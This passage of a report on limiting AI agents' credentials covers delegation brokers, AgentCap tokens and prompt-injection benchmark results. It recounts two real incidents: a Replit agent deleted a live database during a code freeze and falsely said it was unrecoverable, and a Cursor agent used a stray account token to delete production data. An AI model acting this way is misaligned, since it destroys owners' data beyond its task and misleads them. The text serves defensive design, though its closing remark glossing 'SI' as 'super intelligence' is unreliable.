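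The test was also easier than handling refunds at a real shop. Its approved list contained one account, whereas a shop refunds thousands of customers and its list of acceptable payments changes with every sale. ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls, but a check that blocked one legitimate call in four would still have about a 6% chance of allowing all ten.

#### Reach when one agent delegates to another

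In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) study agents that delegate part of their work to sub-agents. They assume that an attacker fully controls the model's output and ask what the surrounding system would still prevent. They consider four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that acquires more permissions than its task needs, and an attacker-controlled sub-agent.

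In their default settings, the frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen offered no protection against any of the four threats. The authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol did slightly better, because they tie each token to one server, which limits what a thief can do with it. But they don't require a sub-agent to receive less authority than the agent that called it.

The evidence behind these verdicts is uneven. Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph, with a script in place of a model. They judged CrewAI and AutoGen by reading the code, and the protocol by reading its text. Their verdict on LangGraph is probably the most reliable, because Mellafe Zuvic's independent study agrees with it.

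They also cite a survey of 7,973 servers that offer tools through the protocol over the internet, which found that more than 40% asked for no credential. A company can't limit an agent's access to such a server by narrowing its credential, so a check on the route to the server may be the company's only protection.

To measure reach, Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker, a program that sits between the agents and their tools. When an agent delegates a task, the broker issues a new token that covers only that task, expires soon and works only for the sub-agent that received it. The broker then checks the token on every call. They compared it with the common practice of giving every sub-agent the same broad credential, in 2,000 random scenarios in a simulated company with 8,100 possible actions:

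| Arrangement | Actions within reach of a compromised sub-agent |
|---|---|
| Shared broad credential | 8,100 in every scenario |
| Broker with a token for each task | 1.5 on average |

The set-up of the simulation largely determines this contrast, since a sub-agent can reach whatever its credential covers, which is everything in one case and one or two actions in the other. Dantuluri and Sundi say the size of the reduction matters less than how reach changes as the company adds tools. It stays the same under the broker but grows with every tool under a shared credential. In the terms used above, the broker shrinks C and puts every remaining action inside M.

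The broker accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens and withstood 11 direct attacks on its design. But a stolen token worked when the attacker could also impersonate the sub-agent it belonged to, so the scheme is no more secure than its method of identifying sub-agents. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds.

The study didn't use a language model, so it can't show whether agents finish their work with such narrow tokens. If a sub-agent discovers halfway through that it needs a third action, it has to go back and ask. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. Unlike Mellafe Zuvic, who published his code, they have not released the code for their broker.

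### Two deletions of live data

The studies used simulations, but the people involved in two real cases have described how agents deleted production databases. These databases hold the live data that a business runs on.

#### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin was using a coding agent from Replit to build an app for SaaStr, a community for software businesses. On 18 July 2025 he posted that the agent had deleted the entire production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reproduces his post and the reply from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

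The database held 1,206 executive records and a similar number of company profiles, according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*. The agent claimed that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin recovered it himself, as Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports.

The agent's access went well beyond its development work and let it change and delete live data. SaaStr describes no runtime policy on the route to the database. The code freeze consisted of instructions to the agent, including eleven warnings in capital letters, and SaaStr says Replit's design made a freeze impossible to enforce. The agent could therefore do anything its access permitted.

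It is less clear that a policy floor would have helped. A sensible floor for coding agents would let them delete test data, as developers routinely do, but not live data. But the app used one database for both, to SaaStr's surprise, so a check could not have distinguished them, and the floor would have had to forbid all deletions or allow them all.

Replit responded by giving each app separate databases for development and production. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent's sessions now connect to the development database, and for most apps the agent can view live data only through a read-only copy. The change limits what the agent can do with its access, and it also lets any future policy distinguish between development and production databases.

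#### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms and similar businesses. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database that PocketOS kept with the hosting company Railway. PocketOS's founder, Crane, published an account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Abdelwahab, a senior member of Railway's staff, published one in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

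The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes that it was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential problem. It searched for another credential and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the job. It used that token to send Railway's API a single request to delete a storage volume, which held the live data.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it allowed every operation on the whole account. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whose fault this was. Crane says that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited. Abdelwahab lists tokens that cover one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, but admits that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious.

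Both may be partly right. A token limited to the staging environment could not have deleted the live data. However, the three narrower tokens on Abdelwahab's list all restrict where a token can be used, not which operations it can perform, and Crane may have needed the broader token to manage the live service's domains. Railway also offers a separate login for outside apps, with finer permissions. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that Railway is now reassessing how finely it divides token permissions.

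The route the agent used to delete the data mattered as much as its token. When a person deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing anything, and the person could undo the deletion during that time. The agent used Railway's API, where deletions took effect at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API, and it recovered PocketOS's data after Crane published his account.

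Neither account mentions a runtime policy that evaluated the request. Crane describes written rules, from both Cursor and PocketOS, against running destructive commands. He concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing". He also quotes a confession in which the agent lists the rules it broke. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

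PocketOS is a clear example of a credential that permitted far more than its purpose required and of a route without the usual protection. Neither PocketOS nor the Replit case is an example of a confused deputy, because no outsider was involved and the people using the agents were entitled to delete their own databases, although they hadn't asked the agents to do so.

The two cases also can't show that policy floors fail, since nobody had one in force. They can't show how often such incidents happen either, because people rarely write about an agent with a broad token that did its job. They do allow a guess at what a floor would have done. A rule at a gateway would have missed the PocketOS deletion, because the agent sent its request from the command line. A hook that read shell commands might have caught it. A sandbox could have blocked the connection to Railway, unless the staging work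 needed that connection too.

Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's Model Context Protocol server. The server issues short-lived tokens, leaves none on the user's disk and offers only a fixed set of tools. He writes that an agent therefore can't "go rogue", but this is true only of requests that go through the server. If a company adopts the server but leaves the old account token in a forgotten file, the agent can still send the same request it sent in April, although Railway would now wait 48 hours before erasing the data.

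## Narrowing what the credential permits

A forgotten token can cause damage only through the operations it permits. A company can narrow those operations in five ways, each of which leaves a different gap. It can give each agent its own credential, take into account the rights of the person the agent works for, limit the role behind the credential, make the credential expire, or tie it to one action on one resource.

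### A separate identity for each agent

Some companies let an agent log in as a person. In a comment to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) relays members' reports of private equity firms whose AI assistants use a partner's login to open email and documents when examining a merger. It also mentions insurers whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The logs then record the partner or the adjuster as the user, so an investigator can't tell whether the person or the agent acted. The agent can also access everything that person can.

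The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which five other government agencies co-wrote, recommends that developers build each agent as a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates. A company would keep a registry of its agents and refuse any agent or key that isn't in it. Microsoft adds a named owner and a written purpose for each agent. It advises companies to keep each agent's identity stable and its permissions temporary, since an identity that changes with every task is hard to manage.

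Suppose the refund company has a chat agent and a telephone agent that share one payment key. If somebody steals the key, disabling it stops both agents. If each agent has its own key, the company can disable the stolen one and leave the other agent running.

However, a separate identity does not reduce what the agent can do. If the chat agent's own key is another secret key, it still permits all 40 operations.

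### Counting the user's rights as well

Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, explains in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* how he would treat an agent that performs a task for one person. The agent keeps its own identity, and each request also carries the identity of the person who asked. The system allows an action only if both of them may take it:

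permitted actions = agent's rights ∩ user's rights

Suppose a trainee at the refund company may approve refunds below $100, and the agent may make refunds below $500. If she asks the agent for a $300 refund, her limit stops it. If a manager with a limit of $5,000 asks for a $900 refund, the agent's limit stops it.

In an example from the Australian guidance, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. An employee outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent's permissions cover both jobs, so it deletes the logs. Under the combined rule, the deletion would fail because the employee had no right to delete the logs.

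*The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock's design published on Cloudflare's blog, adds a third set of permissions, the task template. A template might allow a reconciliation job to read three named tables and post to one channel. When the job starts, the system keeps only the permissions that the template, the person and the agent share, then applies the data owner's rules. The agent can't get more permissions until somebody authorizes a new task.

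Intersection is harder to apply to customers. They have no rights over the company's payment account, so a strict intersection would leave the agent nothing to do. The company first has to write down what a customer may have the agent do, such as look up her own payments or refund her own purchase. Like the earlier rule about logged-in customers, this would protect a stranger's address but would not stop the television refund.

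Thakker would have an agent that serves the whole business run under its own identity, not a user's. His example is an agent that sorts support tickets from every customer. It can read the queue but can change only a ticket's labels and routing.

### Limits on the service, the transaction and the user

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* assigns different limits to different identities. AWS permissions govern AWS resources and not an outside payment account, so suppose the company runs the small refund service described earlier on AWS:

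| Where the limit applies | What AWS uses it for | Mechanism | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service: the role the agent's program runs under | Broad limits on capability | Role and permission boundary | May call the refund service, but never payroll |
| Transaction: the credentials for one run | Limits on a particular operation | Session policy, tags and conditions | May refund orders in this conversation for the next 15 minutes |
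| User: the person the agent acts for | Limits that depend on who is asking | Claims in a token, which the resource checks | May read only this customer's payments |

A permission boundary limits what a role can do, even if a developer later grants the role every permission. A session policy can only narrow the role's permissions, so a careless one may leave the agent with too many of them but can't add any.

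AWS also lets a company use service control policies to set a policy floor on all its agent accounts. Unlike a floor at a gateway, these policies still apply when an agent calls an AWS service by another route, but they tend to be just as permissive.

AgentCore Gateway has one execution role for all the tools behind it, so that role must include every permission those tools need. If the refund tool and a payroll tool share a gateway, a fault in the gateway exposes both. AWS recommends setting outgoing credentials separately for each tool and passing on the user's identity so that each tool can apply its own limits.

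Roles also gain permissions over time. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a read-only role, later asks it to fix the problems it finds, and then grants more access than the fixes require. AWS warns against widening the role whenever the agent hits an access error. It suggests generating a role from logs of what the agent has used and reviewing that role every quarter.

Roles that are modest on their own can be dangerous in combination, as with the agent that could read a database and send email. Microsoft therefore recommends reviewing an agent's combined permissions as well as each role separately.

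Silverlock's design also removes permissions during a task. Once the agent reads data that the policy marks as protected, it loses listed abilities, such as sending data to outside addresses, and can regain them only in a newly authorized task. For example, the support agent could lose the refund tool after opening an attachment. Silverlock reports no tests and accepts that broad versions of this rule will block harmless work. They could block a lot of it, as FORGE's information-flow policy did.

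### Tokens that expire

AWS recommends credentials that last between 15 and 60 minutes. If a developer accidentally writes one to a log file, it has probably expired by the time anyone finds it. A fixed payment key in the same file would work until somebody noticed and replaced it.

Even in fifteen minutes, a program making one request a second could issue 900 refunds of $499 each, or $449,100 in total. A token that can be used to move money therefore needs a limit on the number of calls as well as an expiry time.

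Thakker also warns about refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. If a refresh token is stored next to the short-lived access token, a thief can take both, and the short lifetime gives little protection.

A company can also make a copied token useless to anyone else. AWS can require that calls come from an approved private network. The DPoP standard ties a token to a private key, which the program uses to sign a proof for each request. Silverlock points out that the proof covers the web address and the type of request, but not the request body or the tool's arguments. A refund amount is often in the body, so a faulty component between the agent and the service could change it from $180 to $1,800 without invalidating the proof. He recommends finalizing the complete request before the check and then executing exactly that request.

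None of this helps when the agent itself is misled, because its program holds a valid token and the right private key, and it sends the request from the approved network.

### AgentCap: a token for one action

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a system that issues a narrow token for each tool call. It descends from the capabilities that Hardy proposed after the accident at Tymshare. The company starts by writing a policy. The one below adapts their example of a bank transfer to refunds:

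```
grant refund_payment {
  action: write
  resource: "payments/refunds"
  intent: [refund_customer]
  trust: >= 0.8
  requires: [find_payment]
  ttl: 30s
  budget: 1
  bound_params: [payment_number]
}
```

The token lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. A $180 refund would go through these steps:

1. Before deployment, a compiler turns the policy into rules, and an analyser searches them for conflicts and dangerous combinations. In a customer-service policy, it found that no agent could ever obtain permission to delete a customer, because two of the rules contradicted each other.
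2. The model proposes the refund and declares a purpose, here "refund_customer".
3. The policy engine makes seven checks. The agent must not be under suspension, and its trust score must be high enough. The tool has to be in the catalogue, the purpose has to be on the list, and the payment number has to come from an acceptable source. The agent must already hold a valid token for looking up payments in this session. Finally, the new token must not complete a forbidden combination of permissions.
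4. If every check succeeds, the engine signs a token that specifies the agent, session, action, resource, purpose, expiry time and number of calls. Otherwise it refuses, and the agent receives the reason.
5. The agent's tool interface sends the call and the token to a gateway. The gateway verifies the signature, the expiry time, the remaining calls and the agent's identity, and looks for a revocation. If the call also matches the token's action and resource, the gateway forwards it.

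The declared purpose is weak evidence because the model supplies it. A model that has followed the hidden text in the receipt can declare "refund_customer" for the television too.

The check on the payment number is more useful, but it has a gap here. AgentCap rejects a protected value that appears only in untrusted text, so it would block the refund if the television's payment number were only in the receipt. But the agent also looks up the customer's past payments, and the company would reasonably mark those records as trusted. If they include the television, its payment number appears in a trusted record and AgentCap allows the refund.

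The policy language also has no field for a maximum amount, since "budget" counts calls, not dollars. The company would have to enforce the $500 limit elsewhere. The token does not contain the call's arguments, so the gateway relies on the tool interface to send the same payment number that the engine checked. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao treat the interface as trusted, along with the policy engine, the gateway and the signing keys.

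#### Delegation

Suppose the support agent passes refunds to a sub-agent. It can derive a child token from its own if

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d

where a is the action, r the resource, b the number of calls, e the expiry time and d the number of further times an agent may pass the token on. The marked letters belong to the child. The sub-agent can therefore make refunds and nothing else, and its token can't outlast the parent's.

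The delegating agent signs the child token, and the gateway checks every signature in the chain back to the policy engine's. Revoking a token disables every token derived from it, and an agent in another session can't use any of these tokens. These conditions compare a child token only with its parent, so the company should test whether two sub-agents can each make the single refund their parent was allowed.

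#### The trust score

An agent starts with a trust score of 0.8. Each refusal or abnormal result cuts the score by 30%, and each normal result closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. Three refusals or abnormal results in a row reduce the starting score to 0.27, and AgentCap then revokes the agent's tokens and suspends it.

These defaults are poorly suited to the policy above, which requires a score of at least 0.8 for a refund. A single refusal reduces the score to 0.56, and the agent then needs 79 normal results before it can make another refund. If one agent identity serves all customers, a customer who provoked a refusal could stop refunds for everyone. The company would need a lower threshold or a separate score for each conversation.

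#### Test results

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another benchmark of hidden instructions, with 1,054 attacked cases:

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without and with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, without and with AgentCap | Fall in tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% and 5.1% | 73.6% and 74.9% | 3.1 points |
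| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% and 0% | 75.7% and 75.0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% and 8.6% | 74.1% and 62.2% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% and 0% | 73.0% and 65.4% | 5.9 points |

AgentCap also let agents complete more ordinary tasks than Progent, a system in which a language model writes the policy for each task. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, agents completed 78% of these tasks under AgentCap and 68% under Progent, which often blocked argument values that its policy didn't cover.

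Three kinds of attack still succeeded with GPT-4o. Some targeted only the text of the agent's reply, which a check on tool calls never examines. Some used an argument that the policy didn't protect, and others used a value from a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted.

Each figure comes from a single run, so a difference of a point or two means little. The tests included no attacks adapted to AgentCap. The researchers fixed the policies before testing but wrote them from the benchmarks' own descriptions of tools and tasks. For InjecAgent, they also used its list of the legitimate tool for each task. A company has no such list for its customers' future requests, and the ActGov results suggest that strict rules can block most of the work on unfamiliar tasks.

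In smaller tests of single features, AgentCap gave the agent four permissions for a task where a broad credential would have given it eight. It blocked all three malicious calls in one scenario and all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

The delay was negligible. Issuing a token took a median of 0.067 milliseconds, verifying one took 0.080, and verifying a chain of three delegations took 0.151. A gateway on another machine would add network time.

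Only AgentCap's own gateway recognizes its tokens. The tool behind the gateway still needs a payment key, and an agent that found a copy of that key could bypass the tokens.

### Letting a proxy hold the key

With credential injection, the agent's program sends its request without a key, and a proxy on another machine adds the key before passing the request to the payment service. The refund program already hides the key from the model, but a tool that can read the program's files might still find it. Injection keeps the key out of those files. The PocketOS agent could not have used a token that existed only inside a proxy.

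Thakker distinguishes injection, which limits whether the agent can leak a credential, from expiry, which limits how long a leaked credential works. In the strongest arrangements he describes, the proxy verifies the agent's identity, obtains a short-lived credential for a single call and attaches it.

The proxy still has the key's full authority and uses it for the agent. If it adds the key to every request it receives, it is a confused deputy. It has to check which agent is calling, or any program that can reach it can make refunds. It has to check the action, or a misled agent can request a payout. It also has to check the destination, or an agent could direct a request to an attacker's server and the proxy would send the key there.

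Thakker described other mistakes to Help Net Security. If several agents share one credential behind the proxy, the target service's logs don't show which agent made a request. If the proxy forwards the caller's own token to the next service, the token can be stolen at any service along the way. And a vault on the same machine as the agent only moves the secret elsewhere on that machine.

### The refund key

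For the refund company, the choice of key and the proxy's checks together determine what the agent can do:

| Arrangement | What the agent can do | What it can do if the proxy's checks on agent and action fail |
|---|---|---|
| Secret key in the agent's program | All 40 operations | No proxy |
| Restricted key in the agent's program | 6 operations, with refunds of any size | No proxy |
| Secret key in a proxy that checks only the destination | All 40 operations | All 40 operations |
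| Secret key in a proxy that checks agent, action, amount and destination | 6 operations, with refunds below $500 | All 40 operations |
| Restricted key in the same proxy | 6 operations, with refunds below $500 | 6 operations, with refunds of any size |

The last arrangement is the best, but it requires a payment service that offers restricted keys. Some services issue only a single all-purpose key, and Thakker considers a proxy the only way to keep such a key out of the agent. With a proxy, the company can give the agent a narrow token that only the proxy accepts, as in AgentCap.

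The all-purpose key still permits all 40 operations, so a flaw in the proxy or a copy of the key in an old script exposes all of them. The company should replace the key when it installs the proxy, so that any forgotten copies stop working, and keep the new one only in the proxy. If the payment service can restrict a key to certain network addresses, the company should allow only the proxy's. It can also move surplus money out of the payment account every day to limit the loss from a wrong payout.

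### Why narrow credentials don't replace a runtime policy

Narrowing a credential requires knowing what the task needs. In the draft NIST paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. Silverlock notes that policy writers may grant too much access just to avoid support tickets.

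He proposes comparing the permissions in each task template with those that agents used. A person reviews each proposed change, and approved changes apply only to future tasks. However, logs are an imperfect guide because an unused permission may be necessary for a rare recovery. If one task in 1,000 needs a permission, there is a 61% chance that none of 500 logged tasks will use it. Repeated refusals are also ambiguous, since an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine.

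This objection is much stronger for a coding agent than for the support agent. A programmer may ask for almost anything, but refunds and lookups vary little from day to day. The company can probably list the support agent's six operations correctly the first time and add a seventh if needed.

A company may know exactly what its agent needs but be unable to express it in the credential, as with the three permission levels on a Stripe key. Newer standards may help. According to the Japanese technology site @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, which let a program ask for finer permissions than a general scope, and to transaction tokens, which carry authorization details along a chain of calls. The refund company could not use these standards with the payment service until the service supported them.

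Even a perfectly narrow credential permits mistakes within its scope. A token for one $400 refund on one payment works whether or not the shop charged the customer twice, and it contains no record of the refunds she received last week. Thakker likewise notes that neither short-lived credentials nor proxies stop a hijacked agent from misusing access it is supposed to have.

A runtime policy can use facts that the credential lacks, including the running total, the dispute status and the source of the request. Narrow credentials also need a runtime policy, because some component has to decide whether to issue each token. In AgentCap, this policy consists of seven checks, and the token carries their result to the gateway.

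The credential matters most when the policy fails. Even during an outage that fails open, a key without payout permission can't make a payout.

### What governments recommend

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the Australian-led guidance on 1 May 2026. Its other authors are the US National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. For credentials, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors recommend that organisations

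- limit each agent to the exact resources, operations and times that its task needs,
- replace fixed, long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job ends,
- issue credentials for high-impact actions only at the moment of use,
- prevent agents from changing their own privileges, and
- check identity and authorization at a central policy decision point for each request.

In one of their scenarios, which closely resembles the refund company's, a company uses an agent to sort support tickets and look up account information. The company then adds a scheduling component from another supplier and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component and can use it to change accounts because the agent relies on stored authorization decisions. The attacker then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Either a fresh check of each request or separate,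 narrower permissions would have interrupted the attack.

The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Refunds of up to $499 without approval may well not qualify, since the money might be impossible to recover. Starting with a lower limit would at least be more cautious, and it fits the agencies' advice to expand an agent's access in stages.

The guidance is not law and creates no penalties. Its disclaimer describes the material as general and not legal advice. An insurer or a court might still consult the guidance when deciding whether a company took reasonable care.

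NIST's project is at an earlier stage. The paper by Booth and colleagues, open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026, consists mostly of questions. The project would explore how systems can distinguish agents from people, how to grant and delegate authority, how to link actions to an identity in the logs, and how to track the data behind an action. Standards under consideration include OAuth, for issuing access tokens, and SPIFFE, for giving running programs their own cryptographic identities. The first phase would focus on agents inside organisations, leaving public-facing agents like the refund company's for possible later work.

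Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the paper drew more than 600 responses and that NIST published ten design principles on 27 October 2026. The principles include minimal, temporary and revocable access, and a separation between what an agent may do and what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not satisfy all ten.

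None of this binds a company either. The project's official page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists it as soliciting comments, with a draft project description yet to come. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies now have to use for AI.) NCCoE plans to publish a practice guide, which would show companies how to build an example system from commercial products but would not require them to.
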